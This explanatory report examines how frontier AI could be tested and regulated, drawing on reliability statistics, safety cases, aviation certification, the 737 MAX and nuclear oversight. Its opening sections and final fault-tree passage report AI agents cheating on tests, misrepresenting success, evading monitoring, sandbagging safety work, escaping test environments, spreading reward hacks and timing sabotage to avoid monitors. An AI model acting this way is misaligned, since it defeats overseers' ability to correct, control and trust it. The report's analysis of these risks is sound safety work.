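The gap between top and bottom is far too wide to be due to chance, and a buyer could reasonably avoid the models at the bottom on this evidence. The low rates at the top need more careful interpretation. An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats very occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If a bank's work resembled that one scenario, the average would be badly misleading.

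A model's cheating rate also depends on the task and the instructions it receives. In AISI's own cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, every model tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With that many runs, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the three models may not differ. In Dreadnode's tests, strict warnings against cheating cut the average rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

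Records of real use avoid some of these problems. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which people used agents to write software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. These records are better evidence of how coding agents behave than any staged scenario, but a hospital can't assume that its own agents would behave the same way. Somebody also has to find the sessions in which agents misbehaved, and asking the model is not enough. In experiments by AISI, models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

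Models may behave differently when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. Agents under test have also escaped their test environments. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer.

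The Hugging Face incident was better evidence about behaviour than most behaviour tests, because nobody had staged it to see what the agents would do. The incident also means that anyone who tests dangerous capabilities needs strong containment, which may be expensive for a small evaluator.

### What a clean reliability test leaves open

Reliability is the easiest of the three to define, and statisticians worked out long ago how much a clean record is worth. Suppose the control-room assistant gives dangerous advice with some fixed probability *p* each time, and that each answer is independent of the others. The chance of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

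(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than about 5%. The real rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a million uses a day |
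|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model with no failures in 10,000 trials could still fail 300 times a day if it is used a million times a day, because the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. The same arithmetic applies to successes, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, also at 95% confidence.

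Someone also has to judge whether each answer was safe. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, 10,000 answers take about 830 hours, and three million take about 125 working years. Evaluators can use another model to mark the answers, but then a result of zero failures means only that the marking model detected none. If that model detects only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*.

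### Why nobody can test their way to 10⁻⁹

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. For failures that could destroy an airliner, designers aim for less than one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The rule applies to hours as well as trials, so showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined two apparent solutions. One was to record how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolate the trend. They found that these "reliability growth" models also required far too much testing.

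The other was redundancy, in which separate teams write different versions of the same program and the system fails only if the versions fail together. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is better than the target. But if just one failure in a hundred is common to both, they fail together about once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could not justify assuming independence at such low rates, because they would need the same impossible amount of testing.

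Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing in the same year. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites them in its criticism of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Statistical testing is highly recommended at the standard's most demanding level, despite a caveat in the standard that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini also gave a simple Bayesian version of the problem. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees the system run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

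For AI, an obvious objection is that a developer can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would complete three billion hours in about four months. At roughly $11 an hour, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy, this would cost about $33 billion, which is a great deal of money but no longer implausible for this industry.

Finding three billion hours of realistic work is the harder problem. Complete 40-year records from a thousand control rooms would total about 350 million hours, most of them uneventful. Developers could simulate disturbances, but the result would then depend on whether their simulator resembled a real grid under its worst conditions.

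Few uses of a general-purpose model need a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹. A bank might accept one bad answer in 10,000 from an assistant that drafts letters, and 30,000 independent trials without a bad answer would be enough to support that rate.

### Trials that are not independent, and inputs that change

Even the modest figures are usually too optimistic, because the trials are rarely independent. Suppose the 10,000 questions put to the control-room assistant cover 100 switching procedures, with 100 rewordings of each. The model will probably get most of the rewordings right if it has understood the procedure, and most of them wrong if it hasn't. In the extreme case, it gets either all of a procedure's rewordings right or all of them wrong, so the developer has in effect run only 100 trials. The upper bound is then 3%, or 30,000 failures a day at a million uses.

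Statisticians have a rough correction for less extreme cases. With *m* questions in each group and a correlation *r* between answers in the same group, the effective number of trials is about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.5 in the example, 10,000 questions count as about 200 trials, and the bound is 1.5%. Testers rarely know *r*, so they would do better to write more varied questions than to add rewordings.

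When agents work together, one agent's behaviour can also affect another's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents often copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected by a reviewer. A company that tested one agent alone and multiplied the result by 256 would therefore badly misjudge the risk. An operator that relied on one such agent to check another would also misjudge it, since a bad example could affect both.

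The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If 1% of real questions arrive during severe storms, the test included none of these, and the assistant gets a tenth of them wrong, then at a million uses a day they would cause an average of 1,000 failures a day. That is more than three times the maximum that the clean test seemed to imply. The number would be far higher on the day of a storm, when nearly all the questions are of this kind.

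Operators can reduce this problem by sampling real questions, but the questions change as staff learn to trust the assistant and bring it harder cases. How people use the answers also affects the result. In one clinical trial, people using a model did worse than the model alone. The calculation hardly applies to attacks, because an attacker who finds one input that makes the assistant fail can keep sending it.

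### What a safety case adds

An operator could give up on proving that the model is reliable enough by itself, and argue that the whole arrangement is. A safety case sets out that argument. Return to the grid company whose staff check every recommendation against an independent calculation, and suppose the assistant makes 200 recommendations a day, or 73,000 a year. After 10,000 clean and independent trials, the bound allows about 22 dangerous recommendations a year. The company then slips 300 bad recommendations into simulator sessions, and the staff catch them all, so the bound on their miss rate is 1%. Multiply the two and no more than about 0.2 dangerous recommendations a year should get through, or one every four or five years. (The confidence falls to about 90%, because either bound could be wrong.)

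No affordable test of the model alone could have supported that claim as easily. The safety case also lets a reviewer see which assumption to challenge. The multiplication assumes that staff catch the assistant's real mistakes as reliably as the ones the company planted. If the real mistakes are more plausible, or come at four in the morning when everyone is tired, staff might miss half of them, and then 11 a year would get through. This is the problem with independence that Butler and Finelli described, with a person in place of the second program. The company can test the effect of tiredness by running simulator sessions at four in the morning.

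Developers can write safety cases for frontier models too, though they have to argue for a much broader claim. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four types of argument: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. In 2024, AISI published a template for the first type, applied to cyberattacks. A developer using it would list the ways a model could do damage, choose tasks to represent each, set the test conditions, and argue that a model that fails the tasks could not do the damage.

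The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities faces every difficulty of elicitation, and since December it has been hard to see how anyone could make it about GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI has to rely on its safeguards and its vetting of users instead. As models improve, developers can no longer make this argument and have to depend more on controls and on the model's trustworthiness. The evidence for trustworthiness comes largely from behaviour tests, and a good result on these is weaker evidence than a bad one.

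Advocates of safety cases think they suit a fast-moving technology, because a regulator can demand a convincing argument without first writing a detailed standard for machines that don't exist yet. Safety cases also leave the explaining to the developer, which knows its system best. Critics reply that a company asked to show that its product is safe will look for evidence that it is, and people who look for support for a conclusion tend to find it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this point in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She thinks engineers should try to show how a system could be unsafe.

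In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which had reassured people that it was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the hazard, and had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

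Advocates answer that this was a bad safety case, and that Haddon-Cave wanted shorter, better ones rather than none. They recommend independent reviewers to look for flaws that would defeat the argument. This answer is fair when reviewers know what a good argument looks like. Aircraft engineers had long experience of fuel leaks and hot pipes, so a careful reviewer could have caught the Nimrod's flaw. Reviewers of a frontier model have no comparable list of the ways it might go wrong, and they often depend on the developer for access.

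The critics' objection is therefore much stronger against a developer's claim that its model won't cause a catastrophe than against the grid company's claim about its control room. The grid company can list most of the dangerous switching actions, plant mistakes and count how many its staff catch. A developer that claims its model has no hidden aims can't plant a real hidden aim and check whether its tests find it, and a well-organised document may make the claim look better supported than it is.

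## How does aviation certify aircraft, and what carries over to AI?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on the United States to regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. He compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. In 2023 and 2024 he thought binding rules were premature, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and a law might have required pointless tests. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview has since shown that the dangers are real.

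He wants the outside tests and blocking power that Anthropic proposed in its June framework. The testers could work for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He limits the aviation comparison to "the current stage" of AI, and thinks later models may need rules closer to those for nuclear materials.

Tests before release are only a small part of what keeps airliners safe. Regulators also oversee factories, airlines, crews and repairs, and they accept software largely on evidence that no AI developer can currently produce.

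### From a design to a daily flight

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. The FAA, or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe, agrees with the company which safety rules apply. If the design has a feature that the rules don't cover, the regulator writes a "special condition" for it. The regulator and the company then agree how the company will show that the design meets each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. Some of the requirements are very specific. A wing has to hold for three seconds, without breaking, under one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service. Everyone in a full cabin has to be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked.

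The type certificate covers only the design. A production certificate approves the factory's quality system, so that every aircraft built matches the design that passed the tests. Each aircraft also gets its own airworthiness certificate. The airline needs a certificate based on its maintenance, training and flight operations, and its pilots must qualify on that type of aircraft and return to the simulator for regular checks.

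Regulators can also impose new requirements after delivery, through airworthiness directives. Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC (2026), used one to impose operating limits on some Embraer jets without prior notice, after finding that freezing fog could stall their engines, possibly several at once during take-off. ANAC's *Brazilian Airworthiness Directive* (2025), which concerns other Embraer models, prohibits anyone from flying an affected aircraft until it complies with the directive.

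The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes in the United States. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticize the regulator as well as the airline or the manufacturer. It can't order changes, but it publishes its findings and recommendations. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

Aviation also learns from flights that landed safely. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Airlines also pool their flight data. The United States' *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026) describes a programme to which more than 200 operators voluntarily contribute. Analysts remove identifying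 details and may use the data only for safety.

### How a hazard becomes a requirement

Engineers begin with what an aircraft does, such as steering or braking, rather than its parts. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working, or worked when it shouldn't, and grade how severe the effect would be. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how much evidence the software needs under DO-178C, the standard the FAA and EASA both accept.

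| Severity | Typical effect | Target rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Below 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Below 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
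| Major | Much smaller safety margins, perhaps some injuries | Below 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Below 10⁻³ | D | 26 | The main requirements only |
| No safety effect | None | None | E | 0 | Nothing |

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally, which gave each one a limit of one per billion hours. In addition, no single fault, however rare, may cause a catastrophic failure.

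Ground spoilers, for example, are panels that rise from the wings after touchdown. They destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on the wheels so the brakes can grip. If they rose by mistake just before landing, the aircraft could fall, so engineers would grade that failure as catastrophic. If they failed to rise after landing, the aircraft would need more runway, which is usually less serious. The worse failure determines the level of the spoiler software, so it is level A.

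To meet the target, the designers might use two separate computers, each with its own sensors, and let the spoilers rise only when both indicate that the aircraft has landed. They estimate from experience how often each sensor, wire and chip fails, and calculate how often both computers would be wrong at once. They then look for anything that could make both wrong together, such as a shared power supply or spray from a wet runway.

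If both computers run the same program, a mistake in it could also make both go wrong. The calculation does not assign the program a failure rate. Instead, the developers write down what the program must do, break this into detailed requirements, and trace every requirement to the code and every piece of code back to a requirement. Suppose one requirement is that the spoilers may rise only if the pilot has armed them, the throttles are at idle and the wheels are turning. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes four tests: one with all three conditions true, and one with each of them false in turn. For 30 of the 71 objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

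The FAA accepts software on evidence about how people built and checked it, rather than on a measured failure rate, because nobody could run the billions of hours of tests needed to measure a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply any particular failure rate.

Nobody has proved that meeting 71 objectives makes software safe enough, but the record is very good. When software has contributed to airliner crashes, the trouble has usually been in the requirements rather than in the code. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a shifting wind. One main wheel touched down well before the other, and the tyres slid on the water instead of spinning up. To keep the spoilers from deploying in the air, the designers had required the software to confirm a landing before raising them. This made the spoilers less dependable on the ground,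 and in Warsaw they rose about nine seconds late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

### What regulators accept for machine learning

A neural network breaks the chain between requirements and code. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in July 2024, gives the example of a large network with thousands of weights, the numbers it learns in training. A designer can't derive these from a requirement or explain what any one of them is for. Coverage tests stop working too. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron, so a single test can score 100%. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

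The FAA separates "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It can assess a frozen network as part of a design and reassess each new version. It can't check every version of a system that changes in flight, so in 2024 it expected such systems to remain a research topic for more than three years. It also wants to start with functions that do little harm when they fail.

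Collins Aerospace took a small network through this process. The network recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot can accept or reject. It replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins and the FAA classed it as level D. The company documented the network's design, the conditions it would meet, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved this as a way to comply with existing rules.

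In December 2025 ANAC approved an Embraer system that warns pilots when they may run out of runway. The system uses frozen neural networks and can't operate the aircraft's controls. EASA has since approved a runway alert for Embraer's E2 airliner, but AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions only "predictive algorithms", so the E2 alert may not use neural networks.

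The Collins network replaces a calculation that engineers already knew how to do, so they can check as many of its answers as they like. The target failure rate is also easier to demonstrate if a failure is minor, because 3,000 hours without one would be enough to support that rate at 95% confidence, provided the hours resemble real flights. Engineers seldom have a reference calculation for everything a general-purpose model in a control room might be asked, and the model's failures may be much more serious.

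EASA has moved more slowly towards approvals but faster towards general rules. As of September 2025, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it would initially accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at level A or B. That November, to align aviation with the EU's AI Act, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that cover supervised and unsupervised learning, leaving generative AI for later. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would extend the framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

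In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance on automation with no person present and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The comment period closed in August. A paper that EASA (2026) presented in September still lists large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion.

The two regulators hope to share a standard that the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The first edition would cover only frozen networks trained on labelled examples, up to level C, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). That excludes networks that keep learning in service and, in practice, today's chatbots, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard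 as a draft, with publication due on 31 December 2026, six months later than planned.

The FAA objects that this draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. It wants applicants to measure the finished network, including its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. This is a shift for the FAA, which accepts ordinary software mainly on the basis of how it was developed, and it brings the agency closer to the approach of people who evaluate frontier models. But this approach works best for a network with a few inputs and a known range for each, and nobody could list the valid inputs to ChatGPT.

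Language models appear in the FAA's roadmap only as tools, for example to help people test software or search compliance documents for gaps. The agency is also cautious about using AI in its own work. Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026) report in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* that a participant in the agency's new air-traffic project said the effort isn't focused on "safety critical functions".

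### A simple guard for a complicated component

Runtime assurance sometimes lets engineers use a component they can't verify. A simpler monitor checks the component's behavior and switches control to a plain backup if the component is about to do something dangerous. Only the monitor, the switch and the backup then need the most demanding evidence for that hazard.

Suppose a neural network flies a drone that inspects power lines. The backup does nothing clever: it stops the descent and climbs. The monitor has to act while the backup still has room to recover. If the drone descends at speed *v*, the backup takes *t* seconds to respond and can then slow the descent at a rate *a*, the drone will lose this much height:

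*h* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 10 metres per second, with a two-second response and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, *h* is 20 + 20 = 40 metres. If the height sensor can be wrong by five metres, the monitor must intervene at 45 metres or higher. Above that height, the monitor allows any behaviour from the network.

The FAA still wants to know whether the designers of such systems built the monitor correctly, how confident anyone can be in the backup, and why, if the backup is safe, it isn't used all the time. The last question is easy to answer for the drone, because a backup that only climbs can't inspect anything. The other two are harder in a crowded sky, where climbing may be dangerous. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on work that ended in 2024, examined runtime assurance among other methods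 and still concluded that AI needs new standards and certification processes.

This idea carries over to infrastructure better than anything else in aviation's work on machine learning. A grid company could have an ordinary program calculate the effect of each switching action that an AI assistant recommends, and block any that would overload a line. The company would then need to trust the assistant much less. However, the program would have to use its own readings, because if it shared the assistant's data, stale data could cause errors in both.

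Runtime assurance helps much less against the dangers that Amodei wants to test for. A monitor can't use a simple formula to decide whether an answer about viruses would help a terrorist. Developers put filters around their models, but many of these filters are also trained models and have the same problem as the models they filter.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward. As a result, the nose rose more easily in some steep manoeuvres than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

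At first, MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when sensors detected both a steep angle to the oncoming air and a strong turning force. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the turning-force condition. A single faulty angle sensor could then trigger it repeatedly.

Boeing graded an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. That grade let the company rely on a single sensor. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests simulated the tail movement but not the confusing alarms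 that a broken sensor would also trigger.

The FAA did not catch the mistake. American law lets it delegate much of its work to the manufacturer's employees, who examine their own company's designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA had delegated approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS, and key FAA staff didn't know how powerful the function had become. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong commercial reason to keep training short.

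On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond but did not name MCAS. In December, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

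China grounded the MAX the next day and Europe the day after. The United States followed on 13 March, and the FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. The repaired MCAS compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up.

In December 2020, Congress changed the law to require manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with those employees. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

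For AI, the most important fact about this case is that MCAS did roughly what its requirements specified. An auditor who checked whether Boeing had passed the tests for a "major" function might have found little wrong, because the mistake was classifying it as major. Similarly, a frontier developer decides which of its own danger thresholds a model has crossed, and that decision determines which safeguards and further tests the model gets. Outside evaluators should therefore examine the decision and its assumptions before they look at any scores. Contrary to Boeing's habit, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra, but no federal law required it to.

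Defenders of delegation can reasonably reply that the FAA lacks the staff to do all the certification work itself. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that this would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Manufacturers also know their aircraft better than any official can. And the years of heavy delegation coincided with the safest period in the history of American passenger airlines, none of which had a crash that killed more than one passenger from February 2009 until January 2025.

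Delegation in aviation relies on detailed public rules and a regulator with thousands of staff, and it still failed when the regulator lost track of what it had delegated. Testing led by AI developers mostly has neither such rules nor such a regulator. A government that delegated testing before building its own expertise would be copying the part of the aviation system that failed.

### Does the comparison hold?

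Aviation rules require a system to perform its intended function. A general-purpose model doesn't have one, which is the most common objection to Amodei's comparison. He would presumably reply that the government need only certify that a model doesn't pose any of four severe dangers. That task is narrower, but it may not be easier. The FAA also wants evidence of what it calls "innocuity", meaning that anything in a system beyond its intended function does no unacceptable harm. It considers this the largest challenge for AI, even for the small networks it has in mind. Nearly everything in a general-purpose model lies beyond the function any one customer wants.

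The comparison with aircraft certification works much better for a finished product than for a general-purpose model. A control-room assistant, for example, has a specific function, a known place of use and trained staff, so a regulator could grade its possible failures by severity and require stronger evidence for the more serious ones.

Engineers also understand aircraft far better than anyone understands large models. If a wing holds at one load, engineers can use theory to infer a lot about nearby loads, so a few tests can support a broad claim. With a model, a small change in a question can change the answer completely. Amodei's side can fairly answer that aviation didn't wait for complete knowledge either. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight from metal fatigue after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. A test cabin had survived some 18,000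 pressure cycles because an earlier, harsher test had accidentally strengthened it. Investigators then tested a whole fuselage in a water tank, found the weakness and changed how the industry tests aircraft. Regulation helped to create that knowledge, and it might do so again for AI. But what investigators learned about fatigue from the Comet applied to every later jet, and nobody yet knows which findings about one model will hold for the next.

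Speed is a harder problem. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) note in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* that type certification has historically taken years, and they describe a bipartisan bill to simplify it for air taxis. AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The committee writing the aviation standard for machine learning formed in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, and still hasn't finished the first edition. Supporters of an FAA for AI can argue that a regulator could choose to move faster by testing for a few dangers against a fixed deadline, since most of the tests run on computers. That seems right for tests of hacking skill, but it is less convincing for the evidence aviation relies on most, which engineers collect throughout a project and can't produce in the week before a launch.

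Airlines count flights and flight hours, so investigators can calculate a rate from a handful of incidents. AI developers could in principle do better, because they can log every use of a hosted model, but they don't pool these records as airlines do and have no agreed list of what counts as an incident. Reports would also be harder to keep confidential. Aviation analysts can hide who reported what among more than 200 operators, but readers could often guess which of about half a dozen frontier developers had filed a report. Aviation's method also depends on learning from failures that the rest of the industry survives. It therefore suits bad medical advice or a mistaken switching order much better than an engineered pandemic, which would do too much harm for anyone to rely on learning from it.

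The comparison is weakest for deliberate attacks. A target of 10⁻⁹ assumes that faults occur by chance, so it means little against an attacker. Aviation does have rules on computer security. ARSA (2026), the trade association for aircraft repair stations, lists a special condition that the FAA published in June for a change to the Boeing 757-200. The change would connect previously isolated electronics to outside networks. But the FAA could treat those connections as unusual, while a chatbot routinely has to accept input from strangers. The first edition of the machine-learning standard does not cover information security.

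A type certificate also gives almost no assurance about what someone might do with a sound aircraft. The four airliners that hijackers seized on 11 September 2001 were airworthy. Governments responded with passenger screening and stronger cockpit doors. These made hijacking harder, but the doors also let a Germanwings co-pilot lock out his captain in 2015 and kill everyone aboard. The doors became part of the design rules, so certification can address malice. But for a century it has dealt mainly with machines that fail, and most of the dangers Amodei lists involve a model that works very well for the wrong person or purpose.

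## What do nuclear power, medicines, driverless cars and company accounts offer as models?

People hold up other industries besides aviation as examples to AI developers. In August, Fortune (2026) pointed out that AI companies decide for themselves what counts as passing a safety test, while drug companies and public companies have to satisfy outsiders. But each industry set up outside checks in its own way, and some of those checks depend on things that frontier AI lacks.

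### Nuclear power: inspectors on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases at least two of its inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They read the control-room logs, watch repairs and tests, and ask staff whether they have safety concerns. The NRC has about 150 of these resident inspectors. To keep them independent, it limits them to seven years at one plant and discourages them from socialising with the plant's employees.

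The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* traces the idea of posting inspectors at nuclear plants to a pilot in 1974. Twenty inspectors took up posts in 1978, and after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the NRC quickly extended the programme to every operating plant. According to an NRC report, Congress worried early on that one inspector might not understand every technical field and that daily contact with plant staff might erode the inspector's objectivity. The NRC sends specialists to help with the first problem.

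On-site inspectors can still miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now thinks it can inspect less, citing 25 years of improving performance. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes changes that reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, though each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, lawmakers questioned whether the NRC had considered the combined effect of all its current reforms on safety.

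Resident inspectors for frontier AI would be cheap because there are so few developers. A force the size of the NRC's could put 25 people in each of six companies. Deciding what they should look for would be much harder. A reactor's licence sets limits on how the plant may run, so outsiders can count breaches. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, found that 102 of America's 111 reactors had operated outside their licensed limits at some point between October 1996 and May 1999. No AI developer has a licence that sets such limits. The METR staff inside Anthropic have some of a resident inspector's access, but they are there at the company's invitation and can't call on a regulator to act on what they find.

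### Nuclear power: fault trees

Nuclear engineers also use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely an accident is. They start with an event they want to prevent and work backwards through the failures that could cause it, mapping them in a diagram called a fault tree.

A reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water even after it shuts down. Suppose an imaginary plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years, a rate of 0.05 a year. It has two diesel generators, and each fails on 2% of the occasions when the plant needs it. There is also a 0.1% chance that something, such as a flood or bad fuel, disables both together. The backup fails if both diesels fail separately *or* a shared cause disables them, so the engineer adds those chances:

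0.02 × 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.0014

The plant loses all power if the grid fails *and* the backup fails, so the next step is to multiply:

0.05 × 0.0014 = 0.00007 a year, or about once in 14,000 years

The tree also shows where to spend money. A third diesel generator, exposed to the same floods and using the same fuel, would improve the result to about once in 20,000 years. Halving the shared risk, perhaps by moving one of the existing generators to higher ground, would improve it to about once in 22,000 years.

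Probabilistic risk assessment has been better at ranking dangers than at predicting how often they happen. In 1975 an American government study concluded that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break regulators had focused on. Four years later, a stuck valve and confused operators caused the accident at Three Mile Island. But at Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and its tsunami flooded most of the backup diesel generators. An engineer who multiplied the chances of losing the grid and losing the generators, as if they were independent, would have badly underestimated the danger.

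To build a fault tree for a frontier model, a developer would need a list of accidents and a failure rate for each step leading to them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, finds that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should identify. The failure rates are even harder to establish. Suppose an AI agent sabotages an experiment and nobody notices. For this to happen, the agent has to attempt the sabotage, and both the monitor and the person who reads its alerts have to miss it. Nobody knows how likely the agent is to try. Multiplying the chances of each step would also be wrong, because an agent that could tell when the monitor would miss the sabotage would act then. The grid company in the earlier safety case could at least measure how often its staff missed a mistake.

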